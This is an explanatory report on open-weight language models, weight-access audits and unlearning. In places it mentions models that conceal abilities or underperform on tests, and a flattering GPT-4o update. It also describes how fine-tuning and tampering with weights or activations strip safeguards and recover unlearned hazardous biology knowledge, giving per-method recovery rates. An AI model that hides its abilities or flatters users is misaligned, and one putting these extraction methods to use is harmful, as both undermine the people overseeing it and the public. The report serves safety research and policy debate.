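# Audit tools with weight access as extraction attacks on open-weight models

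## Open weights, audits with weight access, and what can be extracted

An audit of an AI model is a structured examination of the model's abilities and risks. Some audit methods also extract knowledge or abilities that the developer meant to keep from users. Such an audit is the same operation as an attack, and differs only in who runs it, with whose permission, and what they do with the result.

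Before OpenAI released the two gpt-oss language models for anyone to download in August 2025, it trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this "malicious fine-tuning", and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it as "simulating the potential actions of an attacker". OpenAI kept the altered versions to itself and used them to judge whether a release would be safe. Anyone who has since downloaded the model can train it towards the same end and use the result. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts this overlap between testing and attack among the benefits of openness, since testers who play the attacker can work with "the same publicly available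 tooling that adversaries might exploit".

The gpt-oss models are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that most of these releases leave out the training code and data. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own computers and lets outsiders send in text, so it can decide which auditors get deeper access and on what terms. Auditors of an open-weight model don't need the developer's permission for that access.

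### Weights, activations, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, called the gradient. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights in a file of about 61 gigabytes, and a smaller version runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. The weights contain the information the model learned, but no single weight spells out a fact, and nobody can search the file for one as they would search a document.

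Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. In gpt-oss-120b, the text passes through 36 layers of computation, and the main channel between them carries a list of 2,880 numbers for each word or word fragment. Unlike the weights, activations change with the question. They are intermediate results, so they can contain information that never reaches the reply. Activation decoding means trying to translate them into readable words or labels. Whoever runs the model can also overwrite activations partway through the computation and see how the answer changes.

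Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional examples. It uses the same procedure as the original training, usually on a far smaller scale. People use it to adapt a model to a task such as legal drafting, or to a language that the developer neglected. Developers also use it for safety. Refusal training fine-tunes a model to decline certain requests without removing what it knows. Many methods of unlearning, which is meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities, are also fine-tuning. Both safeguards adjust the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them further.

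An adapter achieves something similar by adding a small set of parameters that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Much of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying by matrices, which are large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves such a matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, *B* is 1,000 by 10 and *A* is 10 by 1,000, then *W* contains a million numbers, but only the 20,000 in *B* and *A* need training. The adapter is a small separate file that its owner can attach, remove or pass on.

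Tampering means changing a model's weights or activations to change its behaviour, whatever the purpose. Auditors do this too, although the word suggests bad intent.

### Three levels of access

Most people have prompt-only access, which means they can send a model text and read what comes back. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this "black-box" access, a term borrowed from software testing. An auditor with this access can run sets of test questions and search for wordings that bring out unwanted behaviour. Trying to bring out the most a model can do or tell is called elicitation, and with black-box access it can only be done through prompts. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the outcome depends heavily on which ones the auditor thinks of. The auditor also cannot study the model separately from any filters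 the provider has placed around it.

Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, explains that the customer uploads example prompts with the desired answers, OpenAI updates the weights, and the customer receives an identifier for sending prompts to the new model. The customer can therefore change the weights without receiving a copy of them. Microsoft states that customers cannot download models tuned through its cloud service. The provider can also inspect each stage. Microsoft screens the training examples, halts the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and tests the tuned model before the customer may deploy it. OpenAI runs safety checks on fine-tuned models as well as on its own models. These checks can miss problems, but the provider can also withdraw the whole service. OpenAI is withdrawing its service in stages.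 It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

Weight access, which Casper and colleagues call "white-box" access, is the ability to read and change a model's parameters and internal states. Someone with this access can do everything described so far without going through a provider. They can read and overwrite activations, compute gradients, fine-tune on any examples towards any objective, and attach any adapter. Auditors can use it to investigate questions that are hard to answer by prompting, such as whether a model has an ability it never shows in conversation.

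The boundaries between these levels are not quite settled. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, place fine-tuning on one's own data in an intermediate "grey-box" class and reserve the white-box class for those who can also redefine the training objective. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning only under white-box access and a close variant, "de facto" white-box access, in which an auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. That variant matters a good deal for closed models because it lets auditors examine a model without being able to take a copy, whereas a public release allows both.

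### Four conditions a model can be in

A model may fail to give a useful answer to a question for at least four reasons, and these differ in what an auditor or attacker could still find.

A model may refuse to reveal information that is still in its weights. Suppose a developer trains a bookshop's AI assistant never to reveal how a detective novel ends. The assistant will decline to name the murderer because refusal training has changed its response to the question, but the plot it learned in its original training is still in the weights.

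A model may also conceal what it knows, or underperform. For example, it might do long division correctly in everyday use but get it wrong whenever the question looks like a school test. The user sees a wrong answer rather than a refusal, and could easily conclude that the model lacks the skill. To score audit methods, researchers build test models with planted secrets. They train each model to hide a known fact, behaviour or ability, then check whether an auditor finds it.

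A third possibility is that the developer has trained the model to unlearn. In one standard exercise, part of the MUSE benchmark that *UnlearningSoup* (2026) uses, the model is trained to forget the Harry Potter books. If this succeeds, the model can no longer continue passages from the books or answer questions about them. The training may have erased the material, or it may have left the material in the weights and broken the path from question to answer. In the second case, a little more fine-tuning might restore the path. Fine-tuning is called relearning when an unlearned model afterward shows the knowledge that was meant to be gone.

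Finally, the model may never have learned the thing. The training data for gpt-oss end in June 2024, so reading the model's activations cannot reveal who won medals at the Paris Olympics that summer. Fine-tuning could teach it the winners' names, but they would come from the new examples. Data filtering aims to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject by leaving material on it out of the training data, and OpenAI filtered the gpt-oss data in this way for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Filtering may only partly succeed, because filters make errors and models can sometimes piece together general knowledge from scattered parts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that passed a filter.

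A model trained to refuse or conceal still has knowledge to extract, almost by definition, because the knowledge entered its weights earlier in training and the refusal or concealment was a later adjustment. Unlearning is suspected of leaving knowledge in the weights too, but this has to be tested for each method. When prompted, an unlearned model, a concealing model and an ignorant one can all give the same wrong answer, which is much of the reason auditors want more than prompts.

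### Measuring what a model still knows

To measure whether a model has lost or regained knowledge of dangerous subjects, researchers usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote them to test knowledge that borders on hazardous knowledge or is a component of it, and left out anything they judged too sensitive to publish.

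Each question offers four answers, so guessing scores 25%. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random, it will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 65.5% on the biology questions before any unlearning. By this simple estimate, it could answer about 54% of them without guessing. Successful unlearning should push the score down towards 25%, and successful extraction should bring it back up towards its original level. A score far below 25% would be odd, since a model must be able to identify the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

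A model whose general abilities have been destroyed will also score 25% on WMDP. Researchers therefore also report a test of general ability, most often MMLU, which *ICCU* (2026) describes as roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. If the WMDP score falls and the MMLU score holds steady, the training has reduced performance on the targeted material with little damage to other abilities. The same check applies to extraction, because a model that regains its answers but loses its general competence is not much use. The two tests overlap somewhat, since MMLU includes questions on virology and computer security.

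Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help someone with bad intentions, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They found some support for WMDP as a measure of knowledge, since their models scored about as well on the public questions as on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive. But picking the right answer out of four is easier than producing it unprompted, and much easier than troubleshooting a failed experiment.

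Li and colleagues score WMDP by taking whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, so the model never writes a reply. A model that would refuse the same question in conversation can therefore score well, and WMDP indicates little about whether refusal training works. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a model may have knowledge that does not show in its choice of letter.

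It is also unclear what WMDP scores measure after unlearning. Researchers usually train a model to forget a collection of texts, then use its WMDP score to judge whether it has. *SHRED* (2026) found that only 46.1% of WMDP's correct answers in cybersecurity shared at least one substantial keyword with the collection. In biology 92.9% did, though many of the matches were accidental. A model could forget every text in the collection and still score above chance using knowledge it learned elsewhere. Small differences between WMDP scores therefore deserve little weight, though a swing from near chance to near the original score deserves much more.

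### Why a release cannot be taken back

A developer can roll back a closed model that turns out to have a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and restored the previous version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not roll back. Hosted models also have scheduled shutdown dates, which downloaded weights do not. OpenAI will switch off GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and fine-tuned versions of its hosted models disappear with the models they derive from.

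Developers cannot recall open weights because the copies are ordinary files that anyone can store or repost. A hosting site can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misusers, but someone determined can still find a copy elsewhere. Developers can also publish a patched version, but they cannot make anyone adopt it, and an attacker has every reason to keep the old one.

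Releasing the weights also prevents the developer from monitoring use. A provider that runs a model on its own machines sees the requests, can search them for signs of abuse and can close an account. Someone who runs the model on their own computer sends the developer nothing and can switch off any filter that came with the download. Tse and colleagues add that the developer cannot tell when someone has removed the safeguards, or trace a particular misuse to its source. They call open release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model later but cannot undo the release.

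A developer can test an open-weight model before release only with the audit tools available at the time, but anyone with the weights can also use tools published later. If a better way of reading activations appears two years after release, the developer of a closed model can use it to find a weakness and repair the model it serves. The developer of an open-weight model can use it to find the weakness too, but so can anyone else with the weights, and the developer cannot repair copies that have already been downloaded.

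## Four views of audit tools for released models

A release cannot be undone, and people who study AI risk draw different conclusions from this. Some argue that auditors can't do serious work without the weights. Others stress that a public release permanently gives the auditors' tools to people who mean harm. A third group wants developers to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start, so that nobody can extract it. A fourth asks how much a release adds to what attackers can already do with closed models, the web and existing tools.

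These arguments became a political dispute in the United States in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered action against such models, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging it not to restrict them. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, was the most prominent company not to sign.

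### Serious audits need the weights

Casper and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper on audits that testing a model with prompts "can only show the existence of failures". An auditor who finds a harmful reply has proved that the model can produce one, but learns much less from finding none, because a different prompt might have produced one.

Such a test gives a lower bound on the worst a model can do. Suppose an auditor has ten questions that a model should be unable to answer, tries a thousand prompts, and finds that the model answers three of them correctly. The model can then answer at least three of the questions. If the auditor fine-tunes the model and it answers seven correctly, the lower bound rises to seven. A developer who relied on the first figure would have missed more than half of the questions the model could answer.

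Let *h*(*p*, *m*) be the harm that a reply to prompt *p* from version *m* of the model could do. The worst case is the maximum of *h* over all prompts and all versions that an attacker could make. A prompting test takes the maximum over some of the prompts and a single version, so its result cannot exceed the worst case and may fall far short of it. Fine-tuning adds more versions to the search. The result is still a lower bound, since no auditor can try every modification, but it should be tighter.

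The gap matters most for open-weight models. Attackers usually have to work through prompts when the model is closed, so a prompting test at least covers the right kind of attack, but they can alter an open-weight model first. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases". Few developers seem to take that step. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field for their 2026 paper on open-weight models, gpt-oss was the only leading release they knew of whose developer had reported such tests beforehand.

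Weight access also makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor with the weights can compute which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful reply, whereas an auditor without them has to estimate this from many queries. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then leading closed models, used prompts that researchers had found through automated searches on an open model.

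The most ambitious claim Casper and colleagues made in 2024 is that auditors with weight access could find evidence that a failure is absent. For example, a model might flatter its users by echoing their politics. An auditor who can only send prompts has to collect replies and look for flattery, while one with access to the activations can test whether the activations differ between users who call themselves conservative and users who call themselves liberal. If nothing in the activations distinguished the two groups, the model would have no basis for treating them differently. Casper and colleagues describe these methods as imperfect, and in practice a failed search may only mean that the auditor used a weak one, but prompting offers no comparable way to find evidence that a failure is absent.

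Casper and colleagues also worried about precedent, because they expected regulators to adopt whatever kind of audit had become normal. As far as they knew, every outside audit of a leading closed model up to January 2024 had relied on prompts, sometimes with limited documentation. Companies had lobbied to keep audits this limited. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

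None of this requires a public release, since a developer can give auditors access privately, but others defend release itself. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or interprets models, because their providers disclose too little. Nvidia's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), makes a broader argument from open-source software, where many people can inspect the code and fix what they find. Its signatories expect the same of open-weight models and say closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

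The comparison with software is weaker for misuse than for faults that harm a model's own users, such as bad medical advice or a hidden vulnerability. A company that runs open-source software is protected once it installs a corrected version, and users harmed by a model's faults also want the correction. But correcting a model does not stop an attacker who keeps the old version.

### Release gives attackers the same tools for good

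Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) set out the main evidence for this view in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors. They write that malicious users can defeat an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for a harmful purpose, deleting the code that blocks harmful uses, or reversing the developer's safety training. Bengio and colleagues accept that many users lack the skill or motive to do this, but are concerned about the few who are highly motivated.

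But a malicious user does not need this skill, because someone else can alter a model and share it. Casper and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A November 2025 update to the previous edition of the safety report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), also describes many models that people had fine-tuned for harmful tasks. The clearest real-world harm so far involves image generators rather than language models. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

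The damage can also extend beyond the released model. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where the provider's monitoring would make the same search harder. The attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 worked this way, although researchers carried them out. An audit tool that works on one public model may therefore also help its users attack closed models.

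*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also cites research showing that ordinary users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. Legal restrictions offer limited protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Bengio and colleagues add that it is unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when one party releases a model and another modifies it.

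Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew on several of these points in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. He does not support a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

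Amodei disagrees with the industry letter about who gains from wide access. The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more, and gives biology as the example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Cybersecurity could be different, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before an attacker finds them. Both sides have money at stake, because Anthropic sells closed models and many signatories sell products that benefit from open ones.

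Keeping the weights private does not fully protect a model either. Someone who steals a closed model can apply the same audit tools to it, and the stolen model would lack even the safeguards that a developer might build into a planned open release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

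### Nobody can extract what the model never learned

A third response is to assume that attackers will have the tools and to leave them nothing to find. Casper and colleagues argue for this in the 2026 paper, drawing on experiments by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025). Models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and largest stage of training. Developers have found that knowledge hard to remove once it is in the weights, and people with the weights have repeatedly used a little fine-tuning to undo safeguards added later. Casper and colleagues infer that the training data are a better place to intervene.

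O'Brien worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The institute reports that filtering the data was more than ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training. Its safeguards researchers rank data curation and full-access audits among the most important techniques for managing open-weight models, though they describe their ratings as best guesses.

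If filtering works, it largely removes the conflict between audit and attack, since neither an auditor nor an attacker could recover the missing knowledge. An attacker could still teach it to the model, but would first have to obtain suitable training data. That might stop someone who relies on the model for expertise, but it would matter less to an expert who wants an assistant. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for training data would hinder attackers, and note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

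People who favour filtering also acknowledge that a model can use information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answer. A model that can search the web might find such a text. Human experts search their subjects better than novices do, so a model without knowledge of a subject may also search it poorly, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

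Some dangerous knowledge is also hard to separate from useful knowledge. A model that can find software flaws for defenders to fix has much of the knowledge needed to exploit them. Removing that knowledge would deprive defenders of a valuable tool, so filtering offers less in cybersecurity than in narrow areas of biology.

### Only the added risk counts

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications and information policy, assessed the marginal risk of open weights in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Marginal risk is the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the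 government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had developed this way of assessing risk earlier that year in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask analysts to specify a threat, establish how serious it already is and what defences exist, and only then look for evidence that open models make it worse. They also ask them to consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and to state their assumptions.

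Marginal risk is the expected harm if a developer releases a model, minus the expected harm if it doesn't. If an auditor fine-tunes a model and recovers a hazardous fact that its developer had tried to remove, the safeguard has failed. But the release has added little risk if the fact is also in any university textbook. If the model can guide a novice through work that previously required a specialist, the release may have added a lot. A test of recovered knowledge doesn't distinguish these cases unless someone also tests what people can do without the model.

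Tse and colleagues took the same approach in 2026. They consider the added risk minimal when a model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible, but find that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison. OpenAI did make one for gpt-oss, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). It compared gpt-oss with one of its own closed models and found that rival open-weight models performed about as well on a test of practical biological knowledge. The signatories of the industry letter take a related position, calling for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but do not propose a way to measure marginal risk.

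Whether a released model appears to add risk can depend on which model it is compared with. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build working cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic already had a model with comparable abilities but had restricted it to selected defenders. Using simple techniques, the researchers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious users could do. An open-weight model can therefore add risk even if it is no more capable than an existing closed one, if the closed model's safeguards hold or its developer limits who can use it.

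The AI researcher Nathan Lambert answered on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release, and argued that this weakened the case for banning open-weight models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is evidence against predictions of immediate and obvious disaster. But a month is a short time, attackers have little reason to disclose which model they used, and the developer cannot observe what people do with downloaded copies. Similar evidence over several years would be more persuasive.

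Bengio and colleagues also warn that a series of releases may each add an acceptable amount of marginal risk but together add a large amount. If each of ten releases raised the total risk by 5% over the previous level, the total would rise by about 63%. Each increase would look minor because the baseline would already include the earlier releases. Comparing every model with a fixed starting point as well would show the accumulation.

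Audit tools improve after a release, so a comparison made on release day can also become outdated. Tse and colleagues therefore propose deciding in advance which conditions would trigger a new comparison. Its result could guide defensive measures and decisions about the next release.

### Where the views are compatible

Many of the people involved hold more than one of these views. Casper led both the 2024 paper on auditors' access and the 2026 paper that treats filtering as a promising safeguard. Bengio chaired the safety report and co-wrote the 2026 paper. The UK AI Security Institute recommends filtering to reduce the risk of a release and full-access audits to measure the risk that remains.

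A developer could act on all four views. It could filter the training data, give auditors full access before release, and ask them to modify the model as an attacker would. It could then compare their results with what people can already do, and widen access in stages if the added risk looked acceptable. Bengio and colleagues list filtering, auditor access and staged release as available measures. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar tiered system, in which a model becomes more open as evidence of its safety accumulates.

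The harder disagreement is over what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. The industry signatories want to avoid "premature restrictions" and to respond to harms that have occurred. Özcan and colleagues would keep a model closed until there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed, and warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Better audits alone will not settle this. Every search for dangerous abilities gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so auditors can more easily show that a model is too dangerous to release than that it is safe. Developers may therefore never be able to release a very capable model if they must prove it is safe, but if critics must prove danger, a developer may release a model whose worst abilities nobody has yet found.

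### Five questions on which they part

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on matters that researchers can investigate.

1. Does unlearning delete knowledge, or only make it harder to reach? If it deletes knowledge, developers can remove dangerous material from a finished model before releasing it. If the material remains in the weights, they need to filter it out earlier or accept that someone may recover it.

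2. What do tools that use the weights find that prompting does not? The case for giving auditors the weights depends on a substantial difference. So does much of the concern about attackers using the same tools, which means that evidence of powerful tools strengthens both arguments at once.

3. Can developers keep dangerous knowledge out of a model while preserving its useful abilities? The answer may differ between biology and cybersecurity, and between a model working alone and one that can search the web.

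4. How much do public audit tools add to what attackers already have? An attacker who can download a version with the safeguards already removed may gain little from a new tool. One who needs an ability that nobody has yet drawn out of the model could gain much more.

5. Can auditors have sufficient access without a public release? If they can, the need for audits is no longer a reason to publish weights, though defenders of openness could still argue that a few approved auditors will miss what a large community would find. If they can't, society has to choose between examining a model thoroughly and keeping it under control.

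## Does unlearning delete knowledge or hide it?

Researchers who attacked unlearned models have usually found that much of the supposedly deleted knowledge was still there. A little fine-tuning brings the answers back, and experiments designed to test why show that it mostly recovers existing knowledge rather than teaching the answers again. A few newer methods hold up better, but so far mainly in tests run by their own developers.

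### What deletion would mean

Deeb and Roger (2024) propose a strict definition of deleting a fact in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* For example, most language models have learned that the World Health Organization began in 1948. In a hypothetical world where it began in 1949, a model would have learned that date instead. If unlearning deletes the date, nobody should be able to tell from a model's weights after unlearning which of the two worlds it came from.

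Let *Y* be the correct answer, θ the weights after training and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Deletion requires *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0, where *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable helps in guessing another. Someone who knew every weight would then be no better at guessing the answer than someone who knew none. This definition suits only facts that nobody could infer from general knowledge.

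Another common standard for unlearning is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "true forgetting" only when the unlearned model is equivalent to that one. It distinguishes this from weakening the model's internal traces of the material, and from "behavioral suppression", in which the model merely stops giving the answer to ordinary prompts.

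Neither standard is practical to check in a large model. Retraining costs too much, and nobody can calculate the mutual information between a fact and billions of weights. Researchers instead attack the unlearned model to try to recover the removed answers. If an attack recovers answers it did not supply, the knowledge was still in the model. If it fails, a different attack might still recover them.

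### Eight methods under attack

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a large comparison of this kind in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters, to unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight snapshots from each training run and added one model that another team had released, for a total of 65 models. They then tried 11 attacks on every model. Five used specially chosen prompts, and six tampered with the weights or activations.

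The eight unlearning methods work in different ways. Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the hazardous texts, making the model worse at predicting them, and trains it normally on harmless ones. RMU disturbs the activations that hazardous text produces and is meant to leave the others unchanged. ELM trains the model to write like one that does not know the subject. All eight methods lowered the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 70% to between 24% and 32%, compared with 25% for guessing.

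A simple calculation shows how much of this loss an attack reverses:

share recovered = (score after attack − unlearned score) / (original score − unlearned score)

ELM lowered the score from 70% to 24%, and the most effective tampering attack raised it to 71%, recovering all of the lost points. RMU lowered the score to 26%, and tampering raised it to 57%, recovering about 70% of the lost points. TAR lowered the score to 28%, and tampering raised it to 36%, recovering about 19%.

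The table applies the same calculation to the best snapshot of each method, using the scores that Che and colleagues report.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Share recovered by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% |
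| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% |

TAR looks like the exception, but its model was barely usable, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on a test of written answers, against 7.8 for the original. Such damage doesn't reliably protect a model. Gradient difference left its model almost as damaged, at 1.3, and tampering still recovered 93% of the lost points.

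The usual measures of unlearning did not predict how much tampering would recover. Che and colleagues calculate an unlearning score by taking the drop on WMDP, subtracting the drop in general ability, and dividing by the largest drop that unlearning could ideally achieve. Representation rerouting lowered the model's WMDP score by 44 points and its general ability by only about 1 point. The largest possible drop was from 70% to the guessing level of 25%, so its unlearning score is (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96. TAR scores (42 − 38)/45, or 0.09. Representation rerouting had the highest score of the eight methods and ELM the second highest, yet tampering recovered 91% of the WMDP loss for representation rerouting and all of it for ELM.

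An auditor limited to prompts would also have missed most of this knowledge. The best of the five prompt attacks raised the rerouted model's score by 2 points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40.

Domenic Rosati and Rohit Gandikota, who led the work on RepNoise and ELM, are coauthors, which makes the results harder to dismiss as the work of rivals. But all 65 models were derived from the same original model, so others may respond differently.

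### Recovery or reteaching?

Some of the attacks fine-tuned the models on the same texts that the researchers had used for unlearning. If those texts contain the answers, the model may have learned them again. In that case, its correct answers after the attack would not show that the knowledge had survived unlearning.

In one of their attacks, Che and colleagues updated the weights only once, using biology papers from a collection without hazardous material, and this raised the WMDP score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. A model is unlikely to learn that much from one update, so the knowledge was probably still there. But harmless biology papers may overlap with the test, so this result doesn't fully settle whether unlearning deletes knowledge or hides it.

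Deeb and Roger designed an experiment to test whether unlearning deletes knowledge or hides it. They collected facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, where knowing one doesn't help with guessing another. They trained a model to unlearn all of these facts and randomly divided them into five groups of 157. They then fine-tuned the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth.

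A model that has lost all the facts can relearn four groups this way, but its answers on the fifth will still be guesses. If the facts are only hidden, fine-tuning on four groups may also bring back the fifth, because unlearning suppressed all five together. Any answers that return in the fifth group must have come from the weights, since the fine-tuning examples did not contain them.

They ran this test on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Besides the years, they used groups of MMLU subjects with little in common and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. When both were fine-tuned the same way, the unlearned versions reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on everything it had learned in its original training.

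This 88% is a ratio of two accuracies, so it isn't directly comparable with the shares in the table. If the original model reaches 80% after fine-tuning and the unlearned model reaches 70.4%, the ratio is 88%. But a model that had forgotten everything would still get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right by guessing, which gives a ratio of 25/80, or 31%. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the unlearned model recovers (70.4 − 25)/(80 − 25), or about 83%, so most of the knowledge survives by either measure.

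The experiment depends on the facts being independent, which Deeb and Roger checked with made-up birthdays for made-up people. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays, fine-tuned it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The best accuracy was 31.2%, only slightly above guessing, with a reported margin of error of up to 5.5 points.

They also considered whether the methods fail because developers limit their strength to protect the model's other abilities. They applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%. Fine-tuning still recovered much of the model's knowledge of the years, so even unlearning that badly damages a model can fail to delete the targeted knowledge.

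Two of the three unlearning methods worked better on birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. With those two, the ratio was below 35%. Guessing alone gives at least 25%, so they seem to have removed nearly everything. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores knowledge more superficially than the original training does, which would make it easier to remove, but they tried only one set of facts of this kind.

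Researchers often test unlearning methods by fine-tuning a model on invented facts and then trying to remove them. This keeps the experiment controlled, because the model can't have learned the facts anywhere else. But a method may look better in this test than it would against hazardous knowledge, which models learn during their original training.

Deeb and Roger also checked whether their fine-tuning test could detect more selective hiding, by building a model they knew was hiding something. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to withhold some people's birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the withheld birthdays, against 82% on the rest. Fine-tuning brought accuracy on the withheld birthdays back up to 83%.

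The paper acknowledges two limits to its test. If unlearning hid each fact by a separate mechanism, recovering some facts would not recover the others, and the test would wrongly suggest deletion. The test also works only for knowledge that divides into independent pieces. Nobody knows how to divide a skill such as programming in this way, so the test can't show whether unlearning removes skills, which may matter more than facts for many dangerous uses.

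### Reminding a model with harmless text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) addressed the same objection by fine-tuning unlearned models on text that was related to the forgotten subject but did not contain the answers to the test questions.

In one experiment, researchers made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned it on excerpts without any sentences containing "Hermione" or "Granger". Asked which character fights for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before the fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" afterwards. The name came back in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning, and less often as the unlearning went deeper.

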